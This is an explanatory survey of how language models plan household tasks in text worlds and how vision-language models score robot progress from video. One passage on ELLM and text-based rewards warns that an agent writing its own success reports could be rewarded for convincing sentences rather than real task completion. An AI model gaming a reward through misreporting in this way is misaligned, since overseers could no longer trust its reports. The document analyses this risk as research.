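*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) provides text versions of the tasks in ALFRED, an existing set of household tasks in a simulated three-dimensional house. In ALFRED, the agent receives images and moves in small steps such as "move ahead" or "rotate left". In the text version, it reads a description of the same room and writes commands such as "take mug 1 from countertop 1".

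In the text version, every object has a name. When the agent goes to a countertop, it gets a list of what is there, such as a mug and two tomatoes, so it never has to work out which shape is the mug. The program keeps the state as a list of facts, such as that the mug is in the microwave and that the microwave is closed. The agent has to open cupboards to find out what they contain, but the descriptions it gets are always accurate. If it examines a mug it has washed, it reads that the mug is clean.

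Text worlds allow only a small set of actions. *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), which still uses ALFWorld, gives the language model ten skills in its prompt, including "open", "heat" and "clean", and instructs it to return only a skill. Each action either works completely or does nothing, so a door never gets stuck halfway. Opening the microwave changes its state from "closed" to "open", and a command that can't work gets the reply "Nothing happens".

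An agent that chooses from a list of permitted actions may not learn to work out which actions are possible. Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agents to choose from commands that the game engine supplied. The agents soon overfitted to the training games without learning what can be done with objects or which steps must come first, and they completed none of the tasks in the three-dimensional house. The team then made the agents write their own commands.

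### The same task with a camera and an arm

Suppose the task is to put a clean mug in the coffee machine. The commands below follow ALFWorld's format, but the kitchen is invented. The last column lists judgments needed only with a real camera and arm.

| Command | What the text world settles | What the robot still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Go to countertop 1 | A mug is there | Which object is a mug and not a measuring cup? Where can the robot stand to reach it? |
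| Take mug 1 | The agent is holding it | Is there coffee in it? Should the gripper hold the handle or the rim? Did it slip? |
| Go to sink 1 | The agent is there, with the mug | Will the mug hit the open cupboard door on the way? |
| Clean mug 1 with sink 1 | The mug is clean | Is the tap on? Is water reaching the inside? Is the stain gone? |
| Go to coffee machine 1 | The agent is there, with the mug | Is the robot close enough, and facing the right way? |
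| Put mug 1 in coffee machine 1 | The task is complete | Does the mug fit under the spout? Is another mug in the way? Did it stay upright when the fingers opened? |

In both the text and physical versions of the task, the agent must work out where a mug is likely to be and wash it before putting it in the machine. The agent has little else to judge in a text world, so a model that knows the usual order of steps can seem to judge feasibility well.

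Small errors also add up in the physical version, whereas the same six commands work every time in the text world. If each of the six physical steps works 95% of the time and a failure at any step ruins the attempt, the task succeeds 0.95⁶ ≈ 74% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds only 53% of the time.

### Plans that people accept and a simulator rejects

Before SayCan, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a sensible plan can run. The researchers gave language models the names of 88 household tasks, such as "Get Glass of Milk", and tested the plans in VirtualHome, a simulated house where a humanoid figure follows commands made of a verb and an object. A plan was executable if the simulator could interpret every step and no step broke a rule, such as that the figure must open the fridge before taking milk from it. Ten people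 separately judged whether each plan would complete the task.

The largest model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, wrote plans that people judged correct 78% of the time, but only 8% were executable. Huang and colleagues then tried to turn the model's steps into permitted actions:

1. Find the task most similar to the new one among 204 others, and put its human-written plan in the prompt as an example.
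2. Have the language model write several versions of the next step.
3. Use a second language model to compare each version with all 47,522 actions that the simulator permits.
4. Choose the permitted action with the highest score, add it to the plan and repeat.

With â for a step that the model wrote and a for a permitted action, the score is

score(a) = max over â of [ C(f(â), f(a)) + β × P(â) ]

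Here f turns a phrase into a list of numbers, C measures how similar two lists are, and P is the average log probability of the model's wording. The constant β sets the weight given to P. SayCan's free-writing baseline used a similar method.

| Plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, as written | 8% | 78% |
| GPT-3, mapped to permitted actions | 73% | 66% |
| Codex (12 billion parameters), as written | 18% | 65% |
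| Codex, mapped to permitted actions | 79% | 55% |
| Written by people for the simulator | 100% | 70% |

The simulator could execute 8% of GPT-3's plans, but some of the others were physically possible and failed only because of their wording. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is a reasonable instruction, but the simulator has no such verb. Other plans left out a necessary step. The executability score combines both kinds of failure, and mapping deals directly only with the first. The mapping formula doesn't include the state of the room, so it can choose "grab milk" while the fridge is still closed.

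Mapping also lowered people's ratings of how correct the plans were. The second model handled compound steps badly, such as brushing teeth with both toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans ended early because the simulator had no suitable action. People's judgments were imperfect too. For "Go to sleep", smaller models sometimes wrote only the step "Go to bed", and Huang and colleagues suspect that annotators approved such plans because they also overlooked the missing steps. Readers fill in obvious steps, so a plan can sound more complete than it is.

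Executability alone isn't a good measure of usefulness. GPT-2, a much smaller model, wrote executable plans 39% of the time, mostly by copying the example in its prompt, which was for a different task. *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (2022) later improved on an earlier method in VirtualHome, with relative gains of 310% in executability (about four times as many executable plans) and 147% in correctness.

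### From ALFWorld to ALFRED

ALFWorld lets researchers test one agent on the same kind of task in text and in images. Shridhar and colleagues trained an agent called BUTLER to imitate an expert program in the text version. They then connected it to the three-dimensional house, where an object detector turned each image into a sentence, BUTLER chose a text command, and a controller translated the command into movements.

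The table shows what share of tasks an agent completed after training on all six task types. With "perfect aids", the simulator gave the agent an exact list of the objects in view and moved it instantly to its destination.

| Test | Familiar rooms | New rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Text version | 40% | 35% |
| Three-dimensional house, perfect aids | 37% | 26% |
| Three-dimensional house, trained detector and route planner | 19% | 10% |
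| The same, with goals in people's own words | 8% | 3% |

In new rooms, the agent lost 9 points with perfect aids and another 16 when it had to rely on the detector and route planner, so seeing and moving accounted for most of its loss. But an agent trained only to clean an object and put it somewhere, the type of task that includes the mug task, fell from 74% to 41% with perfect aids and then to 22% with the detector and route planner, so most of its loss came before it had to recognize anything.

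Shridhar and colleagues give object size as one reason for the gap that remains with perfect aids. In the text version, certain objects can go in any container, but in the three-dimensional house a large pot won't fit in a small microwave. They also blame detection errors and collisions, which is puzzling because the perfect aids should have removed both. Another part of the gap may come from how they chose the agents. They trained each agent eight times, kept the version that scored best in the text test, and ran that version in the house. Some of its advantage in text may have been luck that didn't carry over.

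BUTLER is a small network from 2020, so these percentages don't show what current language models can do. The comparison is still useful because the same agent is tested under different conditions. It probably understates the gap for a real robot, since an agent in ALFRED picks up a mug by marking its pixels in the image, with no gripper that can slip.

### Choosing a skill and moving an arm

Tests with newer models also separate knowing which step comes next from carrying it out. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 language models on household tasks without images or movement, giving them the state and actions as symbols such as is-open(cabinet1). The team divided the work into four parts: translating an instruction into a goal, breaking the goal into smaller ones, choosing a sequence of actions, and describing each action's conditions and effects. A model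 did one part at a time while existing data or programs handled the rest, so the team could tell which part had gone wrong.

Models often produced plans that the simulator couldn't run, usually because a step was missing. On tasks from BEHAVIOR, a set of long household activities, 53 of GPT-4o's 100 action sequences ran to the end and 47 achieved the goal. A step was missing in 36 sequences, and only one had an affordance error, meaning an action that doesn't suit its object. "Affordance" here doesn't depend on the agent's body, so the low figure shows only that GPT-4o rarely tried an action on the wrong kind of object.

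The reasoning model o1-preview, which works through a problem at length before answering, did much better. Its sequences ran 91% of the time and achieved the goal 81% of the time, and only 6% had missing steps. Better reasoning can therefore fix some failures in a text world without any new information about the physical world.

Other errors came from the way people write. For the task "serve a meal", every model gave the goal as the chicken being on the table, when the correct goal was the chicken on a plate. People say "put the chicken on the table" and don't mention the plate. Li and colleagues call this habit of leaving out the obvious reporting bias. It also makes the probability of a sentence a poor guide to whether what it describes is possible.

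*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 vision-capable models on 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments. In two environments, the model chooses from a list of named skills such as "find an apple". In the other two, it specifies small movements. For example, it moves a robot arm by writing seven numbers that set the gripper's position, its angles, and whether it is open. The team also tested GPT-4o without images.

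| Test | What the model chooses | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks based on ALFRED | Named skills | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| Rearranging objects in a house | Named skills | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| Navigation | Small movements | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| Manipulation with an arm | Gripper positions and angles | 28.9% | 16.2% |

Images made almost no difference when the model chose named skills, so those tests work much like text worlds. The list of skills already names the objects, and the simulator returns a text message when an action fails, which may give the reason. Removing those messages lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the basic household tasks by 10 points.

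Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best scores on the two tests with named skills, 64% and 68%. The best score on manipulation was GPT-4o's 28.9%, even though the team had made that test easier by drawing numbered boxes around the objects in the images and giving the objects' estimated positions in the prompt. Those positions probably explain how GPT-4o completed 16.2% of the tasks without any image. On the basic manipulation tasks, removing the boxes reduced its score from 39.6% to 27.1%.

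Yang and colleagues also examined 110 of GPT-4o's failures. Misperceiving the scene caused 4% of the failures in the ALFRED-based household tasks and 33% of those in manipulation. Poor planning was the largest cause in both. Planning errors in the household tasks were often missing steps or invalid actions, while those in manipulation involved putting the gripper in the wrong place.

The manipulation test doesn't measure a model's judgments directly, because it requires the model to write gripper coordinates. A planner doesn't have to do that, and SayCan left it to separate policies. But a judge that decides whether a grasp will work needs some of the same information, such as how high the mug's handle is and which way it faces. The low score gives a reason to doubt that these models had that information. The scores are for models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

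### What text worlds are good for

Text worlds take little computing power to run. ALFWorld's text version ran 6.1 training episodes a second, compared with 0.9 in the three-dimensional house, because it didn't have to draw images or simulate physics. It also ran without a graphics processor, which makes it easier to run many copies at once.

Training in text can also carry over to the house. Shridhar and colleagues trained one agent only in text and another only in the house, each for 50,000 episodes, then tested both in the house with perfect aids. In new rooms, the text-trained agent completed 46 of 134 tasks (34.3%) and the house-trained agent completed 31 (23.1%). In familiar rooms, the house-trained agent did better, completing 33.6% of tasks compared with 27.1%. They suggest that training in text let the agent learn the tasks without constant interruptions from physical failures, while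 the house-trained agent learned too much about particular rooms.

A text world also separates reasoning from perception. If a model reads that a mug is dirty and still puts it in the coffee machine, we can rule out a perception error. As with physical-commonsense tests, a low score is stronger evidence than a high one.

Designers can also make text worlds stricter. ALFWorld lets an agent put a large pot in a small microwave because its rules omit size, which designers could add. Rules for how firmly a gripper holds a wet mug are much harder to write, because the grip depends on the shape of the handle, the pressure of the fingers and the amount of water. At some point, testing the grip with a robot is easier than writing the rules.

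### When text determines the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model's judgment of a text can serve as an agent's reward. The reliability of that reward depends partly on who writes the text.

In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3 to compute the reward for training agents. A user describes the desired behavior in words or with a few examples, and during training the language model compares the agent's behavior with that description. They tested this on games and negotiations, including the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Agents trained this way followed the user's wishes more closely than agents whose reward model had learned from labeled examples. In such a game, a record of the moves is a complete and accurate account of what happened.

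*Motif* (2023) applies the idea to NetHack, a computer game that reports events in short messages. A language model compares pairs of messages and picks the one that suggests more progress. Llama 2, for example, preferred a message about finding a staircase to "It's solid stone." The researchers then trained a reward function on these choices. The messages come from the game, so an agent has to reach a staircase to get the message about it. The reward can still overvalue or undervalue a staircase, but it doesn't depend on someone else's account of what the agent did.

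Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, used a language model to propose goals and a separate program to detect whether the agent had reached them. They called the method ELLM and tested it mainly in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which the player gathers materials and makes tools. At each step, a program describes the agent's surroundings, the language model suggests goals such as "chop tree", and the agent acts. A captioner then describes the action in words, and the reward depends on how well this caption matches one of the goals:

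R = max over i of Δ(caption, gᵢ) if this is above a threshold T, and 0 otherwise

Δ(c, g) = E(c) · E(g) / (‖E(c)‖ ‖E(g)‖)

E is a language model that turns a phrase into a list of numbers, and Δ is close to 1 when two phrases mean nearly the same thing. The agent can earn the reward for a goal only once per episode.

A suggestion alone earns the agent no reward. If the language model suggests building a house, which Crafter doesn't allow, the agent can't produce a matching caption. Du and colleagues compared the goals the model suggested with those that earned rewards.

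| Kind of goal | Share of suggestions | Share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible and achievable | 64.9% | 66.5% |
| Wrong for the situation, such as making a table without wood | 13.6% | 1.1% |
| Against common sense, such as "mine grass" | 16.4% | 32.4% |
| Impossible in the game | 5.0% | 0% |

The impossible suggestions used up queries and perhaps some of the agent's time, but the agent learned nothing false from them. With a different prompt, 24.5% of the suggestions were impossible, but none of those earned a reward and the agent explored about as well as before. A missing suggestion could do more harm. The model never suggested making a wood pickaxe, so ELLM never rewarded the agent for it. Even so, ELLM's agents unlocked about six of the game's achievements per episode, while agents that received exact rewards for sensible goals unlocked nine and agents that only looked for something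 new unlocked fewer than three.

The third row shows that ELLM sometimes rewarded the agent for things it hadn't achieved. The program counted a goal as reached if the agent attempted the action in front of the right object. An agent could therefore get the reward for trying to mine grass while facing grass, or for trying to mine stone without the pickaxe that the game requires. The caption then describes what the agent tried to do, which isn't necessarily what happened.

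The risk increased when Du and colleagues replaced the exact captions with ones from a trained model. The agent was then sometimes rewarded for achievements it hadn't unlocked, often because the descriptions shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". For example, suppose an agent collects wood and the caption is "You collected wood from a tree". If the caption's similarity to "make wood sword" is 0.55 (an invented score) and the threshold is 0.5, the agent receives a reward of 0.55 for a sword it hasn't made. The agent also never got credit for chopping grass, because people had described the result, collecting a sapling, instead of the action.

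Exploration got somewhat worse with the trained captioner but was still better than with the methods that looked only for novelty. However, the team captioned only actions that the game had registered as successful, so the captioner could mistake one success for another but could not describe a failed action as a success. A physical robot usually has nothing to filter out failed actions before they are captioned.

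A judge whose only evidence is the sentence "The robot put the clean mug in the coffee machine" should give a high score, because the sentence describes exactly what the user asked for. If the mug is on the floor, the sentence is wrong, and a judge with better physical knowledge would make the same mistake. The danger is greater when the agent writes its own report, because training can then reward it for writing better sentences even if it doesn't get better at handling mugs.

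Du and colleagues suggest that, outside simulation, object detectors or captioning models could write the descriptions. A vision-language model could also score the video of the attempt without a written description.

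## How do vision-language models estimate progress from video?

Given an instruction and a video of the robot's attempt, the model scores each frame by how much of the task is complete, without relying on anyone's account of what the robot did. For "put the mug on the shelf", good scores might be 0 at the start, 40 once the gripper is holding the mug, and 100 when the mug is standing on the shelf. The intermediate scores help in training because a robot rewarded only for finishing may fail hundreds of times before it learns anything.

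Most methods take their definition of progress from recordings of experts. If an expert completes the task in T frames, frame t has the value

V(oₜ; g) = t / T

where oₜ is the image at frame t and g is the goal. Halfway through the recording, the task counts as half complete. This treats time as progress, which is reasonable only because an expert keeps getting closer to the goal. Even then it is rough. An expert who spends 20 of 30 frames lining up the gripper has a score of 67% before touching the mug. For a failed attempt the formula is useless, because it would give the last frame 100%.

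### Four questions about one attempt

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 methods for judging robots and finds that their scores measure different things. In a hypothetical example, a robot has carried a mug most of the way to the shelf, but the mug is slipping out of the gripper. The methods could score this moment differently.

| What the score measures | Question | Answer |
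|---|---|---|
| Success | Is the task done? | No |
| Task progress | How much of it is complete? | About 60% |
| Preference | Is this attempt better than one that knocked the mug over? | Yes |
| Expected return | How likely is this policy to succeed from here? | 20%, because it usually drops a slipping mug |

Of the four answers, only the expected return depends on the policy as well as the video, so retraining the policy to grip more tightly would change it but not the other three.

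Progress and expected return are easy to confuse because both tend to rise during a good attempt. For an expert who never fails, the chance of success is 1 from the first frame, when progress is close to 0. Discounting later rewards makes the two more alike. With a discount factor γ, a reward of 1 that is T − t steps away contributes γ^(T−t) to the expected return. For five frames and γ = 0.9, the expected return is 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.90 and 1, which ranks the frames in the same order as progress but with different values (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1).

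Several of the methods below use the answer to one question as a stand-in for the answer to another, which affects how much we can conclude from their scores.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

An early method, VLM-RM, rewarded an agent according to how well the current image matched a description of the goal. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks that turn an image and a piece of text into lists of numbers, trained so that the lists are similar when the text fits the image. The reward is the similarity between the two lists. ELLM used the same formula to compare a caption, instead of the current image, with the goal.

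Researchers trained a simulated humanoid with descriptions such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". It learned five of eight poses perfectly, including the splits and the lotus position. It managed "hands on hips" in 64% of attempts, and "arms crossed" and "standing on one leg" in none. One researcher judged the videos, counting an attempt as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. The robot learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models. More realistic images also helped. With the simulator's original colors and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic textures raised that to 91%, and a better camera position brought it to 100%.

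A description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" partly matches every frame, since every frame contains a humanoid robot. To reduce this effect, Rocamonde and colleagues added a second description, "a humanoid robot", as a baseline:

R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α proj(s) + (1 − α) s − g‖²

Here s and g are the lists for the image and the goal, scaled to length 1, and proj(s) is the point closest to s on the line through the baseline and the goal. Setting α to 0 gives the simple similarity score, while setting it to 1 keeps only the difference between standing around and kneeling. Values in between usually worked best.

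This method works well for poses because a single image shows whether the robot is kneeling. Putting a mug on a shelf is harder to judge. The mug and the shelf may both be visible from the start, so the task description fits the first frame nearly as well as the last. A single frame also doesn't show whether the arm is lifting the mug or lowering it. *Preference VLM* (2025) describes the similarity reward as often too coarse for manipulation, and shows a reward curve that only partly follows an expert's progress.

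### Asking for percentages

Newer vision-language models take many images at once and answer in text, so one can ask them what percentage of a task is complete in each frame. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tried this with Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. When the frames were in order, the model tended to return steadily rising numbers whatever the video showed. When asked about one frame at a time, it gave answers that were inconsistent with one another.

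Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames:

1. Take 30 frames from the video.
2. Give the model the instruction and the first frame, so that it knows how the scene looked at the start.
3. Add the frames in random order.
4. Ask for a completion percentage, a whole number from 0 to 100, for each one.
5. Put the scores back in the order in which the camera recorded the frames.

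If σ is the random order, the request is

v_σ(1), …, v_σ(T) = VLM(o_σ(1), …, o_σ(T); instruction, o₁)

The model writes the scores one after another, so each score can depend on the earlier ones. The fixed first frame is necessary because many videos make sense in both directions. A video of a robot putting a mug on a shelf, played backward, looks like a robot taking a mug off a shelf.

The method needs no training. An engineer can improve the scores by adding shuffled frames from another recording, labeled with their correct percentages, to the prompt as an example. That recording can show a different task, or a person doing the same task.

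### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues needed to check scores on hundreds of tasks for which nobody had labeled progress. They used expert recordings, in which later frames should score higher, and measured how closely the order of the scores followed the order of the frames. Their measure, value-order correlation (VOC), ranges from −1 when the orders are exactly reversed to 1 when they are the same.

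Suppose a model gives five frames, in order, the scores 10, 30, 20, 60 and 90.

| Frame | Score | Rank of score | Difference from frame number | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 90 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With n frames and d for each difference, the rank correlation is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

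This measure depends only on the order of the scores, so 1, 3, 2, 4 and 5 also get 0.9, even though a model that returned them would rate a finished task as 5% complete.

Any score that rises with time passes the VOC test, as Liang and colleagues point out. A program that ignores the images and returns elapsed time would give any five-frame video scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a VOC of 1.0. The scores and the VOC would be the same if the robot dropped the mug at frame 2 and waved an empty gripper at the shelf for the rest of the video. On expert recordings, comparing the scores with the standard labels wouldn't expose the program either, because those labels are also elapsed time, t/T.

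Shuffling was meant to keep a vision-language model from behaving like this program. When the frames are in order, the model can produce rising numbers from each image's position in the list alone. Shuffling removes this cue, so the model can recover the order only from what the images show. Ma and colleagues tested this on successful and failed attempts. Without shuffling, the two groups' VOC scores were distributed in much the same way. With shuffling, the failed attempts' scores were spread roughly evenly across the whole range, while the successful attempts' scores were distributed differently.

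But shuffled frames still contain clues to their original order. If the gripper closes beside the mug, rises and moves smoothly to the shelf, a model can order the frames by the arm's position. The VOC will be high even though the mug is still on the table.

Ma and colleagues also used VOC to detect success, counting an attempt as successful if it scored at least 0.5. On simulated two-armed tasks, with a policy that succeeded about half the time, accuracy, precision and recall were all 71%, which implies that about 29% of failures were counted as successes. Because VOC measures progress rather than success, this method works to the extent that failed attempts don't look like steady progress.

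On RT-1, a large set of recordings made by human operators, GVL's average VOC was 0.74, compared with −0.08 when the model scored frames one at a time. On 250 harder two-armed tasks, such as folding a dress or hanging up a T-shirt, the median VOC was 0.12 and rose to 0.37 with one example in the prompt.

A low VOC can mean that the model judged badly, that the robot performed badly, or that the camera missed the action. The average for DROID, a large set of household recordings, was −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that many of the low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or hidden objects. RoboNet, in which robots mostly made exploratory movements, scored −0.85. Ma and colleagues attribute such low scores to disorderly behavior, but disorder alone should put the average near 0. A score of −0.85 means that the model consistently arranged the frames almost backward. VOC is also poorly suited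 to wiping or stirring, because the frames have no single correct order.

Low VOC did predict poor training results in an experiment on seven real two-armed tasks. Ma and colleagues trained policies on recordings of people operating the robots, giving more weight to the steps during which GVL's score rose. These policies did better than ordinary imitation on four tasks, equally well on one and worse on two. The two tasks where they did worse had the lowest VOC, 0.09 and 0.19, while the others were all at 0.43 or above. With ten trials per task, some of the differences may be due to chance.

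### Reading the probability of "True"

GVL requires the model to write 30 well-formed numbers, which is a test of following instructions as well as of understanding the video. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that smaller, openly available models understood more than their written numbers showed. Their method never asks for a number. The prompt contains the video so far, a statement that it shows a robot completing the task, and a request to decide whether the statement is true. The score is the log of the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word:

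rₜ = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, prompt)

To get a curve, the program repeats this for longer and longer portions of the video, running the model once for each portion. The method therefore treats the growing probability of "yes" to a question about success as a measure of progress.

Chen and colleagues also tried scoring the probability of the whole instruction given the video, but this worked less well. They suspect the model gives a high probability to any object in view. If the instruction is "peel the apple" and an apple is on the table, the word "apple" is likely whether or not anyone is peeling it. Words that fit the topic distort sentence probability in the same way, and the yes/no question avoids some of this distortion.

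They rescale each video's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1 before drawing curves and calculating VOC. The table uses invented probabilities to show how this changes the scores of a successful and a failed attempt.

| | First quarter | Half | Three quarters | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success: probability of "True" | 2% | 10% | 30% | 80% |
| Success: log probability | −3.9 | −2.3 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
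| Success: stretched score | 0 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1 |
| Failure: probability of "True" | 1% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Failure: log probability | −4.6 | −3.9 | −3.5 | −3.2 |
| Failure: stretched score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |

Both attempts finish with a stretched score of 1 and have a VOC of 1.0, although the model gives the failed attempt only a 4% chance of being complete. The difference shows only in the raw scores. Chen and colleagues therefore use raw scores to compare attempts and stretched scores only within a single video. An online system couldn't use stretched scores, because the program needs the whole video to find the highest and lowest scores.

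Their main test used 497 successful recordings of 113 tasks. With Qwen3-VL, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the average VOC was 0.942, compared with 0.316 for GVL using the same model. To check that the scores didn't just track elapsed time, they paired 150 successful videos with the wrong instructions, and the average raw score fell from −1.68 to −5.04. This is good evidence that the instruction matters. But −1.68 corresponds to a probability of only about 19%, even though the videos show successful attempts, so the score shouldn't be read as the chance that the task is done.

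TOPReward is sensitive to prompt formatting. Companies train chat models on text with special markers around each message. Adding those markers to the prompt cut the Qwen model's average VOC from 0.945 to 0.500. Gemini's interface requires them, which may be part of the reason that TOPReward did worse than GVL on Gemini (0.430 compared with 0.572). TOPReward also can't use some commercial models because they don't provide token probabilities.

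### Training on videos that run backward

The methods described so far use a model without further training. Another approach is to train one on robot recordings, but nearly all of the available recordings show successes. A network trained only on successful videos to output t/T, the fraction of the video that has elapsed, could learn to track elapsed time instead of task progress.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, train a reward model on a small set of demonstrations plus artificial failures. The name refers to rewinding a successful video partway, so that the robot seems to undo its own work. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, who trained a version of the model on a large collection of robot recordings, write the quantity that training minimizes as

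Σₜ (rₜ − t/T)² + (rₜ⁻)²

where rₜ is the score for frame t of a real demonstration and rₜ⁻ is the score for frame t of an artificial failure. The first term pulls the scores toward t/T, and the second pulls them toward 0.

A target of 0 throughout makes sense for a video paired with the wrong instruction. For a rewound video, it would contradict the targets for the successful original, since the two are identical until the rewinding starts. The natural target rises until that point and falls as the frames reverse. Suppose the targets for five frames are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. A network that returns elapsed time gives 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, so its squared error is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.8, compared with zero on the original video. Training on rewound videos therefore penalizes the network for returning elapsed time. As another precaution in the same model, Liang and colleagues give the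 network a position marker for the first frame only, so it can't infer elapsed time from markers on later frames.

Zhang and colleagues report that their reward model beat the alternatives by up to 2.4 times on measures of how well its scores carried over to new tasks and agreed with policy quality. Fine-tuning with its rewards also improved policies on real two-armed robots fivefold. Ratios like these can look large when the baseline is low.

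Rewinding a demonstration produces only failures that look like a success in reverse. No rewound demonstration shows a mug falling, bouncing and rolling after a robot drops it. Tian and colleagues make this objection to artificial failures in general.

### One model for progress, success and preference

Real failures are hard to use with a t/T objective because nobody knows what the target should be. If the gripper closes beside the mug, people can disagree about whether the task is 20% or 40% complete, but they will readily agree that the attempt failed and was worse than one in which the mug reached the shelf.

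*Robometer* (2026) trains one model to estimate progress on a scale from 0 to 1 for each frame, judge whether the attempt has succeeded, and choose the better of two attempts. Its training data include both good and poor attempts. A successful demonstration can supply targets for all three tasks, and a failed one can still help train the model to judge success and compare attempts.

Separate progress and success outputs can help an engineer distinguish a near miss from a finished task. If the progress score is 0.9 and the success output is "no", the robot may have come close and failed. In a model with only one score, 0.9 might mean that or a finished task. The two outputs can conflict, though, and the user then has to decide which one to trust.

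Chen and colleagues tested the 4-billion-parameter version. Its progress scores had an average VOC of 0.858 on their 497 successful recordings. Its success output scored the successful attempt higher than the failed one in 93% of pairs, using 150 successes and 129 failures. The 93% is more informative than the VOC, because a program that returned elapsed time would do no better than chance at ranking those pairs.

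### Reasoning before each score

*Robometer* gives its answers directly. Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, train a vision-language model to write a short explanation first. At each step it receives

xₜ = [g, o₀, the last K frames, pₜ₋₁]

which is the goal, the first frame, a window of recent frames and its own previous score. It then writes what has changed, whether the change helps, and what remains to be done, followed by a score pₜ between −100 and 100. The reward for the robot is ψ × clip(pₜ, −c, c), where clip cuts off values outside the range from −c to c and ψ sets the scale. The previous score keeps the sequence consistent but could also perpetuate a mistake, so Schroeder and colleagues leave it out of some training examples.

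The training labels are the most interesting part, because some of them don't come from time. In simulation, the program knows where everything is, so it can measure the distance from the gripper to the object and from the object to its destination. It combines them as

y = (1 − β) × (gripper to object) + β × (object to goal)

and converts y to a score that rises as y falls. Take β = 0.5 and a mug that starts 40 centimeters from the gripper and 60 from its place on the shelf. At the start, y is 50. When the gripper reaches the mug, y is 30, and when the mug has come halfway to the shelf it is 15. Dividing by the full range of 50 gives progress of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. If the mug now falls and lies 30 centimeters from its destination, with the gripper 20 centimeters away, y goes up to 25 and progress drops to 0.5. Under t/T, it would have kept rising. (The printed formula takes the range from each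 trajectory itself, which would give the best moment of a failed attempt a score of 1. The range presumably has to come from the successful demonstration.)

To get videos with such setbacks, the team inserted random movements into simulated demonstrations. Real recordings lack the measurements available in simulation, so the team went back to scoring those frames by time and reversed some segments, giving each reversed frame the score it had in the original order. They used the same information to write the explanations. For example, if the gripper got closer while the object stayed where it was, the explanation includes that. They made 1.2 million explanations from about 41,000 videos, and trained the model first to imitate them and then to bring its scores closer to the labels.

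A robot arm sometimes has to back away from an object to get a better grip. Liang and colleagues note that a score based on distance can treat this as lost progress, while a score learned from time can give credit for backing away whether or not it helps.

Schroeder and colleagues used the scores as the only reward for robots that started with random movements. The robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 supplied the reward. When the team trained the model to give scores without explanations, the scores became flatter and noisier, so the reasoning seems to improve them. The drawback is that the model has to write a paragraph for every frame it scores.

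### Describing before grading

In *SOLE-R1*, the model knows the goal while it describes the video. Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, argue that this invites trouble, because a model that has just read "put the mug on the shelf" tends to describe the robot as doing so. Their method, Describe & Assess, uses ordinary commercial or open models without further training, and separates the work into steps:

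1. A model receives the instruction and the video and lists the objects in the scene, including ones that have nothing to do with the task.
2. A second request contains the video and the list, but not the instruction. The model describes each frame, with orders not to guess what the robot is trying to do.
3. A third request contains the instruction and the descriptions, but not the video. The model writes what the scene would look like if the task were entirely finished, then gives each frame a percentage measured against that.

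In symbols, with l for the instruction, D for the describer and A for the assessor,

R(video, l) = A(l, D(video))

The list of objects in step 1 is needed because a describer that doesn't know the task may leave out what matters. If the instruction names a particular book, a description of "the book with an orange spine" doesn't help the assessor. The prompt for step 3 also states that progress can go down, and that every score must be 0 if none of the required objects is present.

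Memmel and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The results are Kendall correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how well the final scores rank successful, mediocre and failed attempts.

| Version (all with Gemini 3.7 Flash) | Score |
|---|---|
| Ask for percentages directly | 0.486 |
| Add a written definition of success | 0.561 |
| Separate description, no object list | 0.343 |
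| Separate description and definition of success, no object list | 0.457 |
| Separate description with object list | 0.546 |
| Everything | 0.626 |

Hiding the task from the describer made results worse unless the object list was included to compensate. Adding the definition of success improved results in every comparison. The paper's text reports gains of 0.18 from the definition alone and 0.26 from the whole method, but its table shows 0.075 and 0.14.

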